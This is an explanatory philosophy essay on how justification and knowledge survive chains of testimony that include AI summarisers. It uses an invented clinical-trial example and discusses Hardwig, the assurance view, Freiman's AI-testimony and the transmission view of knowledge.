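# How justification survives chains of reliance that include AI systems

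## What is a chain of reliance?

A chain of reliance is a series of sources in which each takes a claim from the one before and passes it on, ending with someone who believes it. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, history or distant places comes through such chains. Philosophers study the single step, in which one person tells another that something is so, under the name "epistemology of testimony" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge and reasonable belief). Longer chains, many of which now include AI systems, raise the further questions of whether the person at the end has good grounds for believing the claim and what the sources in between must have done for that to be so.

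In an invented case, a clinical trial finds that a drug lowers the rate of relapse in adults under 65 over 12 weeks. An AI research agent, a program that finds and reads papers on its own, extracts the result from the published report. A second AI system writes a summary from the extract. A nurse reads the summary and repeats it to a patient, who comes to believe that the drug prevents relapse. The trial is the *origin*, the point where the claim first gets support from something other than another source's word. The two AI systems and the nurse are *links*, and the patient is the *end user*.

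Nobody in this example lies, but the patient's belief differs from the trial's finding. It omits the age limit and the 12-week period, and it replaces a lower rate with prevention. The patient may be 70, or may expect the effect to last for years.

Neither the trial nor the nurse is quite enough to justify the patient's belief. The trial was sound, but it is good evidence for something the patient does not believe. Although the nurse is honest and the patient has every reason to trust her, she never compared the sentence she passed on with the trial.

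### The basic terms

*Testimony* here means telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, and isn't limited to courtrooms. The nurse testifies simply by telling the patient about the drug, in the broad sense used by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. C. A. J. Coady's definition, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, also requires the speaker to have the competence or authority to state the matter truly. Whether AI output counts as testimony is disputed, but *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users may use it in their reasoning much as they would a person's word.

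*Justification* is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. A traveller who reads on the station board that the train leaves at 10:15 is justified in believing it, even if the railway rescheduled the train a minute ago and has not yet updated the board.

*Entitlement* is a right to believe something without being able to give reasons for it. A small child who sees a dog in the garden is entitled to believe there is a dog there, even though the child could not argue that eyes are reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the term this sense, and he keeps "justification" for cases in which the believer is aware of the entitlement. Other authors use the two words interchangeably, or use "warrant" to cover both.

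*Knowledge* also requires that the belief be true, and not merely by luck. The traveller does not know that the train leaves at 10:15, because that belief is false. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, Wilma's friend Fred, who has a long record of honesty, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred is making it up, but by coincidence Barney was there. Wilma was careful and her belief is true, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows. The patient would be in the same position if a summariser garbled the trial's result and the garbled version happened to be right.

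A *defeater* is a reason for doubt that removes or weakens justification. If the traveller hears over the loudspeaker that the boards are out of order, it is no longer reasonable to believe their listing for the 10:15. Defeaters include doubts that a hearer ought to have but does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*.

### What a single act of telling requires

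The two main positions on testimony start from the shortest chain, one speaker and one hearer. In an example from Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016), a stranger tells someone that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. The hearer has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. May the hearer believe her?

Reductionists, whose position goes back to David Hume, say no. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a hearer is justified if and only if they have positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and have no undefeated defeater. (A defeater can itself be defeated when further evidence answers the doubt.) The name comes from the idea that justification by testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone said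 something, remembers that such people have usually been right, and infers that it is probably true.

Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect them. To confirm Alice's word, a hearer asks Bill. To confirm Bill's word, the hearer asks Carly, and then must either go back to Alice or find a fourth person. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that the global project looks hopeless and asks only for evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance. For Fricker, trustworthiness is a fact about the speaker, roughly that if she were to assert the claim, it would be true. The logician's conditional "if she asserts it, it is true" is too weak, because it holds of any speaker whenever the claim happens to be true. Evidence of trustworthiness is evidence about the speaker's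 character and circumstances, and it is separate from any evidence the hearer has about the claim itself.

In the drug case, the patient has this kind of evidence about the nurse: her training, her record, and her lack of any motive to mislead. None of it is about the two AI systems earlier in the chain.

The main worry about reductionism is that it leaves people with too little knowledge. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without any track record to go on, and a visitor to a foreign city seems reasonable in following a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing next to nothing about the stranger. In reply, Fricker at one stage exempted young children, and Tim Kenyon argues that a hearer can learn a good deal from the setting of a conversation even when the speaker is unknown. Kenyon's reply looks strong for street directions but weaker for a claim passed along a long chain, because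 the hearer can observe only the last speaker's setting and the problem may have arisen several links earlier.

Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say that the hearer may believe the stranger as long as the hearer has no undefeated defeater. Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, entitles a person to accept anything that someone presents as true and that the person understands, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Reid argued partly from childhood that trust in others does not come from experience. If it did, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in children and experience restrains it. An occasional lie does not refute the view, because entitlement in Burge's sense does not require success every time. As Graham explains it, entitlement requires that the hearer's capacity for understanding and accepting speech be working normally and be reliable in normal conditions.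 Entitlement can even persist after conditions become abnormal, if the hearer has no reason to notice the change. What the position requires of people who rely on AI output therefore depends a good deal on what counts as normal for them.

The usual objection to a presumptive right to trust is that it permits gullibility. Fricker calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Critics give the example of an anonymous blogger about whom a reader knows nothing. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, that records how hungry tigers ate some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but Lackey thinks the finder would not be justified in believing it. Some defenders of the right report a different intuition. Others compare the notebook with a case from perception, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,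 in which someone wakes in an unfamiliar place, looks through what seems to be a window, and has no reason to think that it is not a screen. If that person may believe what the window shows, these defenders ask, why may the finder not believe the notebook? Still others accept that hearers must stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness, but deny that accepting this makes them reductionists.

Alertness seems to help less than most people suppose. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) draws on the psychology of lie detection and concludes that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. This weakens the charge of gullibility, but it also removes one possible source of the positive reasons a reductionist looks for. The research concerns deception, however, and nobody in the drug case is deceiving anyone. The patient could watch the nurse closely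 and still not learn that the trial included no one over 64, because a missing age limit does not show in the nurse's manner.

Both positions can therefore count the patient as justified at the last step, the reductionist because of what the patient knows about nurses and the non-reductionist because nothing has raised a doubt. The problem is in the earlier steps, which the patient never sees.

### Repeating, transforming and checking

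A link in the chain can repeat, transform or check a claim. A link that *repeats* a claim passes on the same content, as the nurse does when she reads the summary aloud. Repetition gives the claim no new support, and a slip of the tongue can introduce an error. A link that *transforms* a claim replaces it with another by summarising, translating or drawing an inference. The second AI system does this, and so does anyone who changes "lowers the rate" to "prevents". The new claim needs support of its own, because the trial supports it only if the step from the old claim to the new one is a good one. A link that *checks* a claim compares it with something other than the message that delivered it. The nurse would be checking if she looked up the age range in the trial report.

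One link may do all of these within a minute, and its wording seldom shows which it is doing. When the nurse says "This is what the study found," it sounds as if the nurse has checked the study, but the nurse is repeating a claim.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, works out what this means for AI agents that supervise other AI agents. Everyone who receives a bare approval has to trust each intermediary that relayed it, and learns nothing from it. But anyone competent to examine a recorded reason can do so at any point. Suppose a coding agent reports that it settled a clash between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That is hard to assess. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a component the project had removed, a third party can check this reason and may find that it is false. In the drug example, "verified" is an approval, while "adults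 under 65, 12 weeks, see the methods section" is a reason that the nurse could follow up. Lumbroso's examples of delegated work make the idea concrete, but most are self-reported illustrations, so they don't show how often people in a hurry would follow anything up.

A check also covers only what the checker looked at. In an example from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), an AI agent helping a woman renew her passport checks a draft and records that it is ready, and she then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify acting on the new one. The same can happen with the drug summary. Someone may compare the extract with the trial report line by line and find no errors, but once the second system has rewritten the extract, that check no longer applies to what the nurse reads.

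The drug case is a *serial* chain, in which each link depends on the one before. Suppose the patient instead heard the same thing from the nurse, a pharmacist and a leaflet. Several sources that agree can give more support than one if they are independent, because it would take several separate mistakes for them all to be wrong. But if the pharmacist and the leaflet's author both worked from the AI summary, all three sources depend on it, and the patient can't tell this from the number of sources that agree.

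### Long chains before AI

Chains of reliance existed before AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he had no evidence. He describes such beliefs as cases in which an expert, A, has good reasons for believing a claim, *p*, and a layman, B, has good reasons for believing that A has them. B does not need to have A's evidence, or be able to gather or even understand it. If B cannot tell whether A is competent, B can ask another expert, C, but this makes the chain longer and B still depends on an expert.

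The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Hardwig among the non-reductionists, although he asks B to have good reasons. He lets B choose an expert on the word of other experts, whereas the reductionist condition rules out reasons that ultimately rest only on testimony. Most of a patient's reasons for trusting medicine are the kind Hardwig allows, such as the nurse's licence, the hospital's reputation and the name of the journal. A strict reductionist has to trace these back to something the patient observed.

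More controversially, Hardwig denies that B's reasons are evidence for *p* at all. He argues that the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has studied the matter, and that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The first argument seems too quick. If evidence is whatever ought to raise a person's confidence, then a competent expert's word is evidence for B, even though it adds nothing to the evidence the experts collectively have. Hardwig anticipates a similar reply and says that most of his conclusions need only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. That point is enough for the drug case too, because trust in the nurse connects the patient with the facts about the drug only through somebody who had evidence about it.

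His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided the analysis, measuring 300,000 interesting events and isolating 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not know how the team had reached a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Anyone who tried to repeat the work alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete. Physics is an extreme case, but scientists in general take the role of DNA in heredity or the structure of benzene on trust, much as the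 public does, as the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) observes.

Hardwig boils such work down to five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

C and D each contribute a step of reasoning, while E only accepts the result. Suppose this is the only way to know that *p*, and that nobody who believes *p* knows *m*, *n* and *o* except by relying on others. Does anyone know that *p*?

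Hardwig thinks somebody must know that *p*, or most of science is not knowledge. He offers two accounts of who knows it and leaves the choice to the reader. Perhaps D and E know it "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps no individual knows it but the community of all five does, in which case E may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspects that the communal account will be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower has the evidence. Both accounts face objections. Vicarious knowledge seems to allow a person to know that a quark is a fundamental particle without any idea what a quark is. Communal knowledge requires communities that can know things, and Paul Faulkner argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a group's ability to testify does not show that it has any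 mental states.

The physicists had a protection that the patient may lack. A few of them drafted the article, and the team then met to argue over the techniques of analysis before it went out, so people competent to find a mistake had a chance to find it. The drug chain as described includes no such meeting. Also, every letter in Hardwig's scheme stands for a person who knows something, whereas in the drug chain AI systems take the places of C and D, who did their reasoning in the middle of the chain.

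## Can an AI system be a link in a chain of testimony?

If an AI summariser takes C's place in Hardwig's scheme, the chain of reliance continues, because the nurse still relies on the summary. It may no longer be a chain of testimony, though, which would affect what the nurse is entitled to believe. Non-reductionists hold that we can trust testimony unless we have reason to doubt it, but few people would trust a device that way. If the summary is more like a reading on a blood-pressure monitor, the nurse may first need grounds for thinking that the summariser works.

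Most philosophers of testimony have held that only persons can testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this view: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something one can trust as well as rely on. The last assumption draws on Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which can be betrayed, and mere reliance, such as relying on a shelf to hold, which can only be disappointed. Freiman accepts that conversational AI meets none of these conditions, but thinks philosophers then need another concept for what people learn from it.

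### Giving one's word

The *assurance view* explains why intention and responsibility might matter. On this view, to tell someone something is to vouch for it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling from giving evidence. The nurse can add to the patient's evidence by showing the patient the trial's results, but to tell the patient that the drug works, she has to say so and invite the patient to trust her. She must intend the patient to gain a reason to believe the claim, and that reason must come simply from the patient's understanding what she is doing, not from evidence. The reason is *prima facie*, so a good enough doubt can defeat it.

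Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) separates believing the speaker from believing the statement. A patient might believe what a nurse says because the nurse looks relieved. Believing the nurse means accepting an assurance that she was free to give or withhold, and by giving it she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says.

An AI summariser seems unable to meet the requirements of the assurance view. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers it reasonable, though not certain, to presume that current systems lack mental states, and notes that some philosophers are more optimistic. But even a system with intentions would also have to be able to answer for what it said.

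A related argument concerns sincerity. Bernard Williams held in 1973 that a machine's printout is an "assertion" only in scare quotes, because asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. On his view, a machine that prints something that does not match its internal state has broken down rather than lied. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) reports that Philip Nickel disagrees, holding that a machine's speech is insincere if its designers deliberately make it depart from the truth. A call centre's automated "your call is third in line" may give whatever number the designers think will keep callers waiting, and car makers set speedometers to read high. In both cases the designers are the ones deceiving, so the examples don't show that a machine could itself give an assurance or betray one.

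Jennifer Lackey objects to the assurance view because eavesdroppers can also learn from testimony. Suppose a second patient is listening behind the curtain, knows the nurse equally well and has no more reason to doubt her. The nurse has invited only the first patient to trust her, yet it is hard to believe that only the first patient is justified. Defenders of the view can reply that only the first patient has the right to send anyone who challenges the belief back to the nurse. That may be so, but having this right does not make the belief more likely to be true.

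The objection supports counting AI output as testimony less than it seems to, because the eavesdropper overhears someone vouching for a claim to someone else, while nobody vouched for the AI summary to anyone. Posthumous diaries are a closer comparison. Lackey counts Sylvia Plath's diaries as testimony, and under Lackey's definition it is enough that people reasonably take an act of communication to convey the information. That definition would seem to include chatbots, but Lackey also reserves testimony for persons, with their intentions, desires and motives.

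### Does a mind have to stand behind the words?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum essay posted under the name TsviBT, raises the worry in a more practical form. An LLM, or large language model, is a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The essay argues that readers care mainly about the thinking that produced a text, and that a model's text isn't produced by the right kind of thinking. Two identical texts can therefore deserve different treatment. A human author stakes some reputation on a claim, so readers can keep track of how often that author is right. They can also ask what a term meant or which alternatives the author rejected, and trace the claim back to "the root testimony". According to the essay, model text blends what many people have said and drops the sources, so repeating it creates a false appearance of consensus. *Epistemological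 Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives a technical version of the argument, describing a model's answer as a walk through a graph of likely next words that involves no belief.

The essay seems to overstate its claim that there is no mind behind the text to gain new information or correct itself. Commenters objected that models given a hard task do look things up and fix their own mistakes. TsviBT replied that the essay meant a deeper kind of investigation that produces new concepts. A stronger point in the essay, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that even if models turned out to have minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who posts it.

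A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true may need only a source that is usually right, even if it has no mind. Elizabeth Fricker accepts this, though she calls automated announcements "fake testimony". In her view, a traveller who learns that a machine is reading the departure times over the airport loudspeaker has no less reason to believe them, because what matters is that the announcement relays what is known.

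One commenter on the forum essay compared two imaginary posts, one giving a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers and the other collecting Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turns out to have written both, the number is as valuable as before, but the accounts are worthless. The number is a special case because anyone can check it without relying on its source, so the loudspeaker is a better example of what reliability can do.

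Readers take the drug summary, like the airport loudspeaker, to relay something known. But the airport system announces the time that someone entered, while the summariser used new words. The summary relays what the trial's investigators know only if those words keep the original meaning, which they do not.

### Passing the buck

Suppose the patient's daughter asks how anyone knows that the drug prevents relapse. The patient does not have to defend the claim and can say, "The nurse told me. Ask her." Philosophers call this *epistemic buck-passing*. A hearer who is challenged may refer the challenger to the speaker, who took on the job of defending the claim when telling it to the hearer. Someone who had worked the claim out from evidence would have to defend it alone. The idea fits naturally with the assurance view, but Sanford Goldberg argues that reductionists can accept it too.

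Among Hardwig's physicists, responsibility for justifying a claim passes back until it reaches somebody who has the evidence. In the drug case, it passes from the patient to the nurse, who has not read the trial and so points to the summary.

She could ask the summariser the daughter's question, and it may well give a good answer, with the age range and a quotation from the results. The daughter can check the quotation and use it as evidence, but it would be equally good evidence if a search engine had found it. If the answer is wrong, she cannot hold the summariser responsible.

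The daughter might turn instead to the company that built the AI system. Goldberg's position on thermometers, as Freiman and Miller present it, suggests that she would get little from the company. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for its general reliability, but only Sam is responsible for the reading of 38.2°C. By contrast, when Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she is responsible for that specific claim. Like the thermometer's makers, the company can vouch for an error rate, but nobody there has seen the sentence about relapse. Freiman describes this as a problem of what Helen Nissenbaum calls "many hands", in which so many people contribute to the output that the usual conditions for blaming one of them do not hold. Freiman does not try to say how they should share the responsibility.

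The nurse cannot pass the challenge to the trial's investigators either. They will answer for their own finding, but they never said that the drug prevents relapse. The nurse therefore has to answer the challenge, as the first person in the chain to have vouched for that sentence.

Human links sometimes decline responsibility for defending a claim too. In an example that Freiman and Miller base on the film *The Policeman*, Constable Azoulay wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Her answer, "I'm fine," comes back along the same route as "She's fine." If Azoulay objects that Betty was ill that morning, the paperboy may fairly answer, "I'm only passing on what I've been told." Freiman and Miller use the case against Goldberg, because the people in the middle are responsible only for accurate transmission, as instruments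 might be. But the paperboy can decline further responsibility only because Betty is at the other end and said the same thing, apart from the pronoun, whereas nobody at the other end of the drug chain made the claim in the summary.

### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Freiman and Miller think that a plain yes or no is too simple. They ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers understand both in the same way and learn from both for the same reason. Christopher Green goes further and concludes that machines do give testimony, since the hearer exercises the same abilities and has the same experience whether the source is a person or a machine.

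Freiman and Miller prefer the term *quasi-testimony*. A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if it meets two conditions. The machine's makers must have designed it to produce that output in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony to the people receiving it. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or is sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in that context. A date stamp on a photograph qualifies, because people read it as they would read "this photograph was taken on this date". An ECG trace does not qualify, because it is not in language. People can have *quasi-trust* in sources of quasi-testimony, which is an expectation that the output ought to be right and not just a prediction from past performance that it will be.

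Freiman and Miller kept the "quasi" because of four differences from human testimony. Machines could not joke, and they worked from scripts in narrow settings. They also made mistakes no person would make, such as charging a driver US$81 billion for a tank of petrol, and they lack moral worth. Freiman and Miller said that the notion would need rethinking if the technology changed in these respects. The first two differences no longer hold for current chatbots.

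Their definition doesn't specify whether each output must conform to the norm or whether it is enough that the designers built the system to conform, and the difference matters for chains. If each output must conform, the summary that changed "lowers" to "prevents" was not quasi-testimony, although the nurse had no way of noticing. If the design is enough, the summary was quasi-testimony, much as a lie between people counts as testimony, but then its being quasi-testimony gives the nurse no reason to believe it.

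Freiman's later concept, *AI-testimony*, does without the norm. Its three conditions are:

- The output states a proposition, or lets the user infer one.
- An AI system generated the proposition, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
- The user experiences the output much as they would experience testimony from a person.

A defibrillator's pre-recorded instruction to attach the pads and a phone reading aloud a brother's text message both fail the second condition. A virtual assistant that reported 2,414,347,324 COVID-19 vaccine doses as of 21 June 2021, using World Health Organization data, meets all three conditions. Freiman treats questions about intention, responsibility and trust as questions about the people and institutions behind the system.

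Under the formal definition, a person obtains *knowledge* by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this is too broad. If a chatbot guessed and happened to be right, its user would count as having knowledge, despite being in the same position as Wilma, whose friend made up a story about Barney that happened to be true. The definition works better as a description of a kind of source, leaving open whether that source is reliable.

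Bell objects that the second condition also leaves out cases that matter. A student runs an essay question through several language models, picks one answer and hands it in. The professor realises that a model wrote it, yet learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony. This is a serious difficulty for studying chains, because people in them constantly select, trim and forward what AI systems produce. Bell also complains, more generally, that a new concept does not settle when to rely on the outputs it covers.

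### Reading an instrument

In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) argues that when Google Maps shows a traffic jam and a driver believes it, the driver has not received testimony, because the app has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. The driver has instead used an instrument, like a thermometer or a compass. Grindrod borrows the category of instrumental belief from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, and adds that such a belief is justified only if the user has positive reasons to think the instrument reliable.

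Grindrod's argument rests partly on an example in which an app appears on Bertrand's phone and displays a message saying that someone in California has read his paper and was not particularly impressed. Bertrand has no idea who made the app, how it works or how accurate it is. Grindrod thinks Bertrand clearly has no default right to believe the message. Grindrod also argues that the usual complaint against reductionism, that people rarely have the reasons it requires, has less force for apps, because they behave more stably than people and do not set out to mislead. A user can build up a track record for an app, take a friend's or the maker's word that it is accurate, or reason that a reputable company would not have released a bad one. Taking someone's word would not satisfy a strict reductionist about testimony, but Grindrod requires only that the belief not rest on the app alone.

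This is persuasive for traffic reports but weaker for a language model, which will answer questions on almost any subject. A good record with train times is little evidence of how it handles the age limits in clinical trials. The summary is also harder to classify than the traffic report. Grindrod counts a belief as testimonial when it comes from a web page found by a search engine, because a person usually wrote the page and the algorithm only located it. By that standard, an AI agent that copies a sentence from the trial report passes on the investigators' testimony. A system that rewrites the sentence produces something closer to an instrument reading, and one summary can contain both.

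The summary still depends on people if we call it an instrument reading. Freiman and Miller point out that instruments are reliable because people keep them reliable. Even atomic clocks drift, so the bureau that produces standard time takes a weighted average of several and recalibrates those that stray too far.

Mallory (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of language in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On widely accepted theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the program has no communicative intentions and follows no linguistic conventions. Users nonetheless learn from it by treating the program as a speaker in a game of make-believe. Similarly, someone can learn where Crotone is by being told that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, without believing that Italy is a boot. If Mallory is right, the nurse who repeats the summary is the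 first to mean anything by its words.

### Testimony in practice and as a model

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) observes that people argue with chatbots, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, cite their answers and lose patience with evasive ones. Using terms from Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, Petruzella concludes that people treat these systems as *informants* rather than as *mere sources* of information, such as thermometers. Petruzella limits the claim to ordinary conversational use, admits that the evidence is not formal social science, and allows that researchers and developers may consistently treat outputs as data. The paper mainly criticizes the habit of taking a model's word about the Battle of Hastings while dismissing out of hand what it says about its own inner states.

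The description of everyday use seems right, and Petruzella argues from it that people who rely on a source for their beliefs have already granted it some standing and ought to be consistent about it. But a chain of reliance needs more than consistency, because people can hold a source to the standards of testimony even when it doesn't meet them, as when they consult horoscopes and complain that they are vague. A nurse who argues with the summariser until it apologises still has to find out whether the revised summary is accurate.

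Bell recommends modelling an AI system as a human testifier, which means reasoning as if it were one unless it obviously differs from a person in some way relevant to the question. This avoids the question of what AI output really is. Bell justifies the approach with Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. The model (a human testifier) and the target (the AI system) must share observable features, those features must produce or ground the property of interest in the model, and no known difference may undermine that connection in the target.

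Bell's worked example is Amber Ross's argument about opaque AI, which adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts. One condition is that the layperson has not done the expert's reasoning. A simple translation would allow deference whenever no person or transparent system has done the AI's task. That would excuse people from checks they could easily make, so whoever adapts the condition has to return to the human case to find what is missing. Ross's condition is that no person or transparent system has done the task on the scale at which the opaque system will do it.

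The method partly suits the drug case. A tired junior doctor might also leave out the age limit, so what people know about hurried human summarisers is a sensible place to start. But Bell lists sincerity and being an appropriate target for resentment among the human features that AI lacks, and these are the features that matter when the daughter wants someone to answer for the claim. Bell also concedes that the method gives little direct help with questions about a system's internal make-up, such as what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief.

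### Accountable trust in science

When no one can answer for an AI system's output, that is a problem for science as well as for patients. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) begins with what Koskinen calls the "necessary trust view". On this view, scientists who depend on one another, as Hardwig's physicists did, need a kind of trust that includes honesty and care and that can be betrayed. Peer review and good record-keeping limit the risk of betrayal, but they too depend on people doing them honestly.

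Instruments have fitted into chains of testimony because somebody understands each of them and takes responsibility for it. A biologist who does not know how a microscope works can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement because they are *essentially opaque*, Paul Humphreys's term for a process whose relevant steps no human could fully know. Even their developers cannot follow them, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. In one experiment, researchers printed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture, and it is not entirely clear why it worked. Scientists would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but might miss a subtler mistake.

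The obvious reply, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend, is that scientists may rely on an opaque process if validation shows that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen accepts this as a good description of what scientists do, but objects that it replaces trust with reliance and leaves out responsibility. Counting the scientist and the system as one extended agent doesn't help either, because the human part still cannot explain how the whole reached its result. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account that fits both current practice and the necessary trust view. This is a weaker claim than that AI-based results are unjustified.

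One objection to the necessary trust view is that it asks for too much. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and they can answer for doing so by pointing to trials. Someone could answer for a summariser in the same way, by testing it and standing behind the results. Koskinen also agrees that opacity is harmless when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it separately. A summary can also be checked separately, since anyone with the trial report can compare the two without knowing how the system produced the summary. In the drug chain nobody makes that comparison, so the nurse can rely only on the system's general record, if she knows it.

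### What the classification changes

For a reductionist, it matters little whether an AI summary is called testimony. The nurse needs evidence of reliability whether her source is a colleague or a summariser, although for a summariser test results take the place of facts about character and motive. For a non-reductionist, the classification can determine whether she needs that evidence at all. If the summary is testimony, or close enough to it, she may believe it until something raises a doubt. If it is an instrument reading and she knows nothing about the instrument, she is in Bertrand's position, however trustworthy she seems to the patient.

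The classification also determines who can be asked to defend a claim. On the assurance view, the investigators vouch for their report and the nurse vouches for what she tells the patient, but nobody vouches for the summary that connects them. A hospital could partly restore the connection by naming a pharmacist to check each summary against the trial and sign it. The daughter could then question the pharmacist, whether or not the summary counts as testimony.

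Whether the summary counts as testimony does not affect how often the summariser leaves out an age limit, or what the trial found. If a junior doctor had written the same summary, it would have been testimony by anyone's definition, but a patient of 70 still could not have learned from it whether the drug works at that age.

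## Must every link know what it passes on?

If knowing something requires believing it, and current AI systems have no beliefs, then the AI summariser in the drug chain does not know what the trial found. On an old and natural view of testimony, nobody can transmit knowledge they do not have. Greco's *The Transmission of Knowledge* identifies this idea as a recurring theme in the literature. On this view, the nurse cannot get knowledge from the summariser, and the patient cannot get it from the nurse, even if the summary is perfectly accurate and includes the age limit and the 12 weeks.

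### Knowledge as something handed on

On the *transmission view*, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer and never creates any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the view into two claims, which go by the names Sufficiency and Necessity:

- *Sufficiency*: if a speaker knows that *p*, and a hearer believes that *p* on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated defeater, then the hearer comes to know that *p*.
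- *Necessity*: a hearer knows that *p* on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows that *p*.

Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare this to paying a bar tab. If you have no money, a friend can pay for you only if the friend has some.

Much of the transmission view's appeal comes from an analogy with memory. Someone who never knew where they parked the car cannot come to know it by remembering. Memory preserves knowledge over time, and testimony seems to pass it between people in much the same way. But philosophers disagree about memory too. Jennifer Lackey, the main critic of the transmission view, has argued that memory can also generate knowledge. If she is right, the analogy would count against the view.

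Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, gives what seems a better motivation. He imagines a country where everyone is blind and people tell their neighbours practically everything they know. However much they talk, none of them will learn that blood is red, because no visual information ever enters the conversation.

Similarly, the *inheritance view* holds that whatever evidence justifies the speaker's belief also justifies the hearer's. In David Owens's example, someone proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true. The friend's belief then rests on the proof, although the friend has never seen it. The view would suit long chains well, since the patient's belief could rest directly on the trial data.

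In Leonard's objection to the inheritance view, two detectives investigate a theft. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each infers that there was exactly one thief and tells you only that. You seem clearly justified in believing it. But if you inherit the detectives' evidence, you now have strong evidence against both Steph and Seth, which together does not support there being exactly one thief. The objection seems right. Evidence that stays in a detective's file does not affect a hearer's belief the way it would if the hearer had read the file. A patient is in the same position if two clinics say that a drug works but relied on trials that contradict each other about whom it works for.

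### When the speaker knows and the hearer does not

Lackey's *compulsively trusting* hearer is a counterexample to Sufficiency. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn has no reason to doubt it, so every condition in Sufficiency holds. But Quinn would have believed Kevin just as readily with massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking, so Lackey concludes that Quinn does not know Kevin is moving.

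Graham and Bachman point out that defenders of the transmission view can answer this by adding a condition about the hearer, since they never thought that knowledge would pass to someone who accepts a claim irrationally. That is fair, but the added condition excludes many people. A nurse who would repeat whatever the summariser produced, however absurd, does not gain knowledge from it when it happens to be right.

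In other cases the hearer is sensible and the problem is with the speaker. Fred Dretske's George can unerringly identify a Médoc as a Bordeaux. He can also recognise a Chianti, but he vaguely believes that Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux, so he thinks Chianti is a Bordeaux too. After drinking Médoc at a dinner party, he tells a friend that he had Bordeaux. George knows this, but Dretske thinks the friend cannot learn it from him, because George would have said the same after drinking Chianti.

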